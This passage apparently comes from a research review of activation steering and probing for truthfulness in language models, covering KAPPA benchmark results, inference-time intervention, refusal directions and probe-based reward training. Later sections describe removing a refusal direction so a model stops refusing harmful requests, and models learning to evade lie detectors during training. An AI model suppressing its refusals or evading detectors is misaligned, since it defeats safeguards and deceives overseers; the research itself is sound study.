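| BBQ, religion | 67.6 | 68.8 | 78.1 | 79.6 | 80.5 | 80.3 |
| BBH, algorithmic reasoning | 45.1 | 50.1 | 50.7 | 51.0 | 53.6 | 55.4 |
| BBH, language | 59.6 | 60.2 | 63.5 | 61.1 | 63.6 | 66.2 |
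| GSM8K, school maths | 32.6 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 50.3 |
| MMLU, humanities | 58.6 | 60.7 | 62.0 | 59.9 | 61.9 | 62.5 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 74.0 | 70.5 | 73.4 | 78.8 | 79.1 | 79.0 |
| MMLU, science and maths | 54.7 | 54.2 | 54.9 | 65.2 | 65.6 | 65.4 |
| PubMedQA, biomedicine | 75.7 | 76.0 | 75.7 | 72.3 | 73.0 | 72.0 |

The widest gaps are on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, and BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes. The probe leads by 2.5 to 5.5 points on reasoning tests. It has no real lead on most knowledge tests, and the difference is at most 0.2 points for either model on ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions.

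On TruthfulQA, KAPPA closed 86% of the gap for Llama but only 25% for Qwen. Accuracy also rose when Park and colleagues redrew the wrong options ten times, so these results do not depend on a lucky choice of options. Across the ten draws, average accuracy rose from 56.4% to 73.7% for Llama and from 59.9% to 64.7% for Qwen.

The number of layers changed had a large and irregular effect. On TruthfulQA, Llama reached 67.8% with one layer changed, 65.6% with three, and 73.5% with six. On the religion questions, three layers gave 76.5% and six gave 68.8%. Changing six layers also lowered Llama's score by 3.5 points on social sciences, where there was no gap to close. The main results include accuracy and agreement with the probe, but not how many right answers became wrong.

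Qwen's small gain shows that the prediction probe shares a weakness with other detectors: it learned to recognise the model's choice, but the directions that reveal a choice need not be the ones that determine it. At the layers it changes, KAPPA makes the prediction probe's scores favour the option that the knowledge probe scores higher. Yet Qwen's final answers agreed with the knowledge probe on only 67.3% of TruthfulQA questions, up from 61.8%. Strengthening the intervention helped somewhat. With one layer, raising the multiplier from 30 to 80 increased Qwen's accuracy from 60.6% to 64.2%.

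The gap on TruthfulQA was smaller in larger models of the same family. The probe's accuracy exceeded the model's by 22.2 points on Qwen3 4B, 14.2 on Qwen3 14B and 9.6 on Qwen3 32B. With a multiplier of 80, KAPPA raised the largest model's accuracy from 79.5% to 84.0%, closing about half of the gap.

A fixed vector also helped on this benchmark. Park and colleagues compared KAPPA with contrastive activation addition, which adds a difference-of-means vector at one layer. The fixed vector raised Llama's accuracy to 62.3% and Mistral 7B's from 40.7% to 52.8%, slightly above the 51.0% that KAPPA reached on Mistral with one layer and the standard multiplier. This may work because right answers on TruthfulQA have enough in common, since many of them reject a popular belief. A vector that steers the model towards such answers could then favour the right option wherever it appears in the list. The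 comparison may understate how much fixed vectors can help, because the researchers used a strength of 1 throughout instead of tuning it.

### Does KAPPA correct the model or overrule it?

KAPPA replaces the prediction probe's scores with the knowledge probe's scores. If those scores alone determined the output, the model would give the knowledge probe's answers. On a multiple-choice test, it is easier to get those answers by returning the option that the knowledge probe ranks first. On TruthfulQA, that would have scored 76.3% for Llama, compared with KAPPA's 73.5%, and 80.1% for Qwen, compared with KAPPA's 64.1%.

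KAPPA passes on the probe's answer, which is clearest where the probe was less accurate than the model. On the maths questions, Qwen3 14B was right 63.5% of the time and the probe 56.6%. Applying KAPPA to one layer raised the model's agreement with the probe by about ten points and lowered its accuracy to 53.0%. Park and colleagues count the higher agreement as a narrower gap, but here the model also changed some right answers to wrong ones.

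KAPPA's success on Llama shows that a signal written along the prediction probe's directions can affect the output, but not that Llama had the right answer available and failed to use it. The knowledge probe was trained on labelled examples, and on TruthfulQA it may have partly learned what correct options look like. A classifier given only the text of the questions and options would test this. It would also be fairer to compare KAPPA with a model trained on the same examples than with the unmodified model. KAPPA does not need many labels, though, since it still beat the unmodified model when the probes were trained on a tenth of the training data.

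Park and colleagues explain the gap by the angle between the directions two probes use, one to detect the right answer and the other to detect the model's choice. In late layers, this angle is nearly 90 degrees, about the same as between random directions. Across eight benchmarks, the gap was wider where the angle was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.98 for Llama and 0.62 for Qwen, though the Qwen correlation is not statistically significant. Some of this correlation is to be expected, because where the first probe can find nothing beyond the model's own choice, both probes learn to detect much the same thing, so their weights are more alike and they agree more often. The angle may therefore be another measure of the gap rather than its cause.

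Knowledge probes trained on one benchmark usually gave little or no improvement on another, and some made the results worse, which suggests that they had mostly not found a general signal of correctness. Among the better cases, probes from the BBH language tasks raised agreement on the maths questions by 4.8 points, and probes from TruthfulQA raised it on BBQ's age questions by 5.7. TruthfulQA and BBQ use different option labels (1 to 4 and A to C), so KAPPA is not only promoting particular answer tokens. On algorithmic tasks, probes from other benchmarks generally corrected few answers and disrupted more.

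Free-form answers are a more useful test of KAPPA than multiple-choice questions, where a system could just print the probe's prediction. Park and colleagues applied the multiple-choice probes at one layer while Qwen 2.5 7B wrote free-form answers. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA and from 89.7% to 89.9% on the age questions, but fell from 91.6% to 90.7% on the maths questions.

Qwen answered 47.8% of the maths questions correctly when it had to name an option at once, and 91.6% when it could write out an answer. The knowledge probe reached only 50.3%, so most of what Qwen needed to solve these problems was not linearly decodable before it started to answer. This looks mostly like what Villuri and colleagues call absence, for which the remedy is further computation.

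### Truthfulness and refusal

Much of the early optimism about steering came from two methods that added a fixed vector to a model's activations. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make models more truthful on TruthfulQA. They trained a separate probe on each attention head of LLaMA-7B to tell true answers from false ones, and the best probe was 83.3% accurate. At each of the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, they added a difference-of-means vector pointing from false answers to true ones, scaled to how much the head's output normally varies in that direction.

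The procedure adds the same vector to a given layer at every token, whatever the question. Li and colleagues point out that the vector can be stored permanently in the model's weights. It therefore can't contain the answer to any particular question.

Their main score multiplies the share of answers that are true by the share that are informative, so that a model cannot do well by answering "I have no comment" every time. The score doubled for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. For Vicuna, another such version, it rose from 51.5% to 74.0%. The results for LLaMA-7B itself were more modest, and a prompt containing example questions and answers did better than steering. Each method in this table could use 5% of the TruthfulQA questions:

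| Method | True and informative | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 30.5% | 25.7% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 36.1% | 24.2% |
| Inference-time intervention | 43.5% | 25.9% |
| Examples in the prompt | 49.5% | 32.5% |
| Examples and intervention | 51.4% | 32.5% |

The intervention made LLaMA-7B's written answers more truthful but barely affected which multiple-choice answer it assigned the highest probability. It seems to have changed how the model responded more than how it ranked specific claims. For Alpaca and Vicuna, however, multiple-choice accuracy rose by four to six points. The intervention also gave small gains on three other sets of questions without any adjustment, including 4.5 points on MMLU.

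Stronger steering produced more replies of "I have no comment". Judging by the published scores, the share of Vicuna's answers that were informative fell from about 93% to 84%. All three models also became worse at predicting ordinary web text.

Even in 2023, the directions that best detected truth were not the best for steering. In a separate comparison on LLaMA-7B, steering with difference-of-means vectors scored 42.3%, compared with 34.8% for the probes' weights and 31.2% for random directions. Wang and Veitch later found that when the edits were learned through training, editing random heads worked about as well as editing selected ones. This undermines the idea that the probes had located where the model handles truth.

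The other early success concerned refusals. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that removing one difference-of-means direction from a chat model's hidden states largely stops it from refusing harmful requests, and that adding the direction makes the model refuse harmless ones.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, reviews later experiments in which families of directions, rather than a single one, could control refusal. It also describes evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, and may still represent a request as harmful after an attack has suppressed the refusal. Steering along the refusal direction can therefore change a model's response without changing its assessment of harm, which the response should depend on.

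*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, such as those based on safety rules or a lack of ability. Each kind had its own direction, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between correct and incorrect refusals. In signal detection theory, this resembles moving the threshold *c* without improving *d*′.

Truthfulness on this benchmark and refusal are the same kind of target as questions about invented countries. In all three cases, one general way of responding, such as declining, expressing doubt or rejecting a common belief, is right for a large share of the inputs.

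The BBQ questions partly fit this pattern too. "Undetermined" is the right option for about half of them, but Llama chose it only 13% to 27% of the time, compared with 38% to 51% for the knowledge probe. So a large part of KAPPA's gain on BBQ may come from making the model more likely to choose that kind of answer.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found a similar division when it compared steering with prompting. Steering had the greatest advantage on broad tendencies such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and power-seeking. It did 40 to 60 points worse than prompting at making a model play a specific role, such as Marie Curie or a doctor. Steering also easily strengthened the tendency to hallucinate, by more than 60 points relative to prompting.

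Broad tendencies are also hard to change in isolation. *SteeringSafety* (2025) measured how steering one behaviour affects others. Social behaviour and moral judgement changed most, by about 5% in most of the models and by more than 10% in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering that reduced hallucination usually had small side effects. But in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, steering against one type of hallucination made political views and implicit biases fluctuate widely. The side effects depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour, so a test on one model does not reliably predict the side effects in another.

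*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures side effects more systematically. It first finds how strongly each behaviour can be steered before the text becomes incoherent, then records how fast each of 67 behaviours changes as steering strength increases. These measurements would show, for example, whether a vector that reduces made-up answers also makes a model less willing to help.

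### Learning the intervention from examples

KAPPA takes its directions from two probes. Representation fine-tuning, or ReFT, learns them by adjusting the intervention until the model produces the desired text, while the model's own weights stay fixed. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) writes the main version, LoReFT, as

*h*′ = *h* + *U*(*V*ᵀ*h* + *b* − *U*ᵀ*h*)

where *U*, *V* and *b* are learned, and the columns of *U* have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. If the prediction probe's weights had those properties, KAPPA's update would take exactly this form, with the prediction probe's weights as *U* and the knowledge probe's as *V*. In both methods, *V* determines what to read from the hidden state and *U* determines where to write it. LoReFT trains both for their effect on the output, which avoids the problem that limited KAPPA on Qwen.

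*From Weights to Activations* (2026), a review of steering methods, rates LoReFT highly for reliability. It cites strong results on commonsense reasoning and instruction-following, with 15 to 65 times fewer trainable parameters than LoRA. The commonsense results show that an intervention on hidden states can raise accuracy even when the right answer varies from question to question, if it is trained to do so. However, LoReFT needs about as much training data as LoRA.

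Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, tried a compromise that keeps a probe's direction and learns only how far to push along it:

*h*′ = *h* + (*c* · *h* + *a*)*d*

Here *d* is the probe's direction, and *c* and *a* are trained separately for each layer. The strength can change from token to token. In one example, the method made one field of a JSON record more positive and another more negative in the same reply, which a single fixed strength cannot do.

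They tested the method on 11 tasks and four models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, training each intervention on only ten example replies. It beat using a fixed strength on nearly every combination of task and model, and it matched or exceeded LoRA and a variant of ReFT. The small training set favours a method that starts from a probe, because LoRA and ReFT have to learn both a direction and a strength from so few examples. Most of the tasks also had the same target for every prompt, such as writing C++ or sounding more positive, and each task had only 50 test prompts.

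Hsu and colleagues also found that, on several tasks, steering along a random direction worked once training had set the strength, though usually less well than steering along a probe's direction. The directions that ReFT and LoRA learned steered concepts effectively but detected them only slightly better than random directions did. A trained intervention can thus control a behaviour without detecting it, so its success is weak evidence about what the model represented beforehand.

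### Training on a probe's scores

A probe's scores can also guide changes to the model's weights. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims in long answers. They first had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check Gemma's claims using web search. They then trained one probe to find factual claims and another to predict which claims Gemini would mark as false. The second probe had an AUROC of 0.94.

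When this probe flags a claim, the system prompts Gemma in a separate context to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes, also trained on Gemini's judgements, score the retraction or correction. Reinforcement learning then adjusts Gemma's weights to raise these scores. When the trained model is in use, the system samples 32 responses to each flagged claim and keeps the one with the highest probe score.

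The full system reduced false claims by 58%, but only a small part of this came from a change in what Gemma wrote unaided:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into the answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Retractions and corrections resolve flagged claims | 13 |

Inserting corrections also worked without training. The original Gemma made roughly 31% fewer false claims when the same probes flagged its claims and its own corrections were inserted. Much of the benefit therefore comes from telling the model that something it has just written may be wrong. This requires a detector but no change to hidden states or weights.

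The system still detected far more false claims than it corrected. The probes detected 56% of the trained model's false claims. Of those, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the remaining 42%, so it replaced only about one in eight of all its false claims with an accurate statement. About 15% of the claims the probes flagged were not false.

Prasad and colleagues checked for side effects more thoroughly than most steering studies do. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, while scores on nine other benchmarks changed by one point or less. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as it had before training (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not become more truthful by saying less. With corrections inserted, the number fell to 59.1. In rare cases, repeated or severe corrections caused the text to degenerate.

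The probes chose between Gemma's corrections better than Gemma did when asked to grade them from 1 to 10. With 256 samples per claim, the probes' success rate was nearly 15 points higher. As in many of these comparisons, the probes, unlike the model's own grading, had been trained on labelled examples. The labels came from an outside model with web access, so the probes are partly a cheap substitute for that model. Scoring with probes cost about $3,800 over 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini.

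Training on a detector's scores carries a risk that steering does not, because the model may learn to evade the detector instead of becoming more honest. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports both outcomes. Its detector depended mainly on whether a reply was true, but also on irrelevant cues. The researchers could exploit those cues in a handwritten reply, and a model could learn to do the same through training.

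Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent evasion by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, whose hidden states the training could not alter. After training, the probes chose equally good corrections whether they read the original model's hidden states or the trained model's. The researchers caution that longer training might change this. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) also tests whether the unwanted property is still detectable after training, varying the number and type of probes and whether they are frozen or updated during training.

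Ordinary training, which ignores internal signals, can widen the representation-output gap. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) gave models information about whether a claim was true and measured how closely their statements followed it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people prefer, cut this measure from 0.575 to 0.269. The models' answers to multiple-choice questions suggest that their representation of the facts had not degraded as much as their reporting of them.

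*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reviews similar evidence about admitting ignorance. In one study, fine-tuning made models worse at saying "I don't know", although probes trained before the fine-tuning could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions. In another, reinforcement learning rotated the direction that carried the information. A new probe could decode it as well as the old one had, but interventions built on the old direction, including KAPPA's, might need refitting whenever a developer updates the model.
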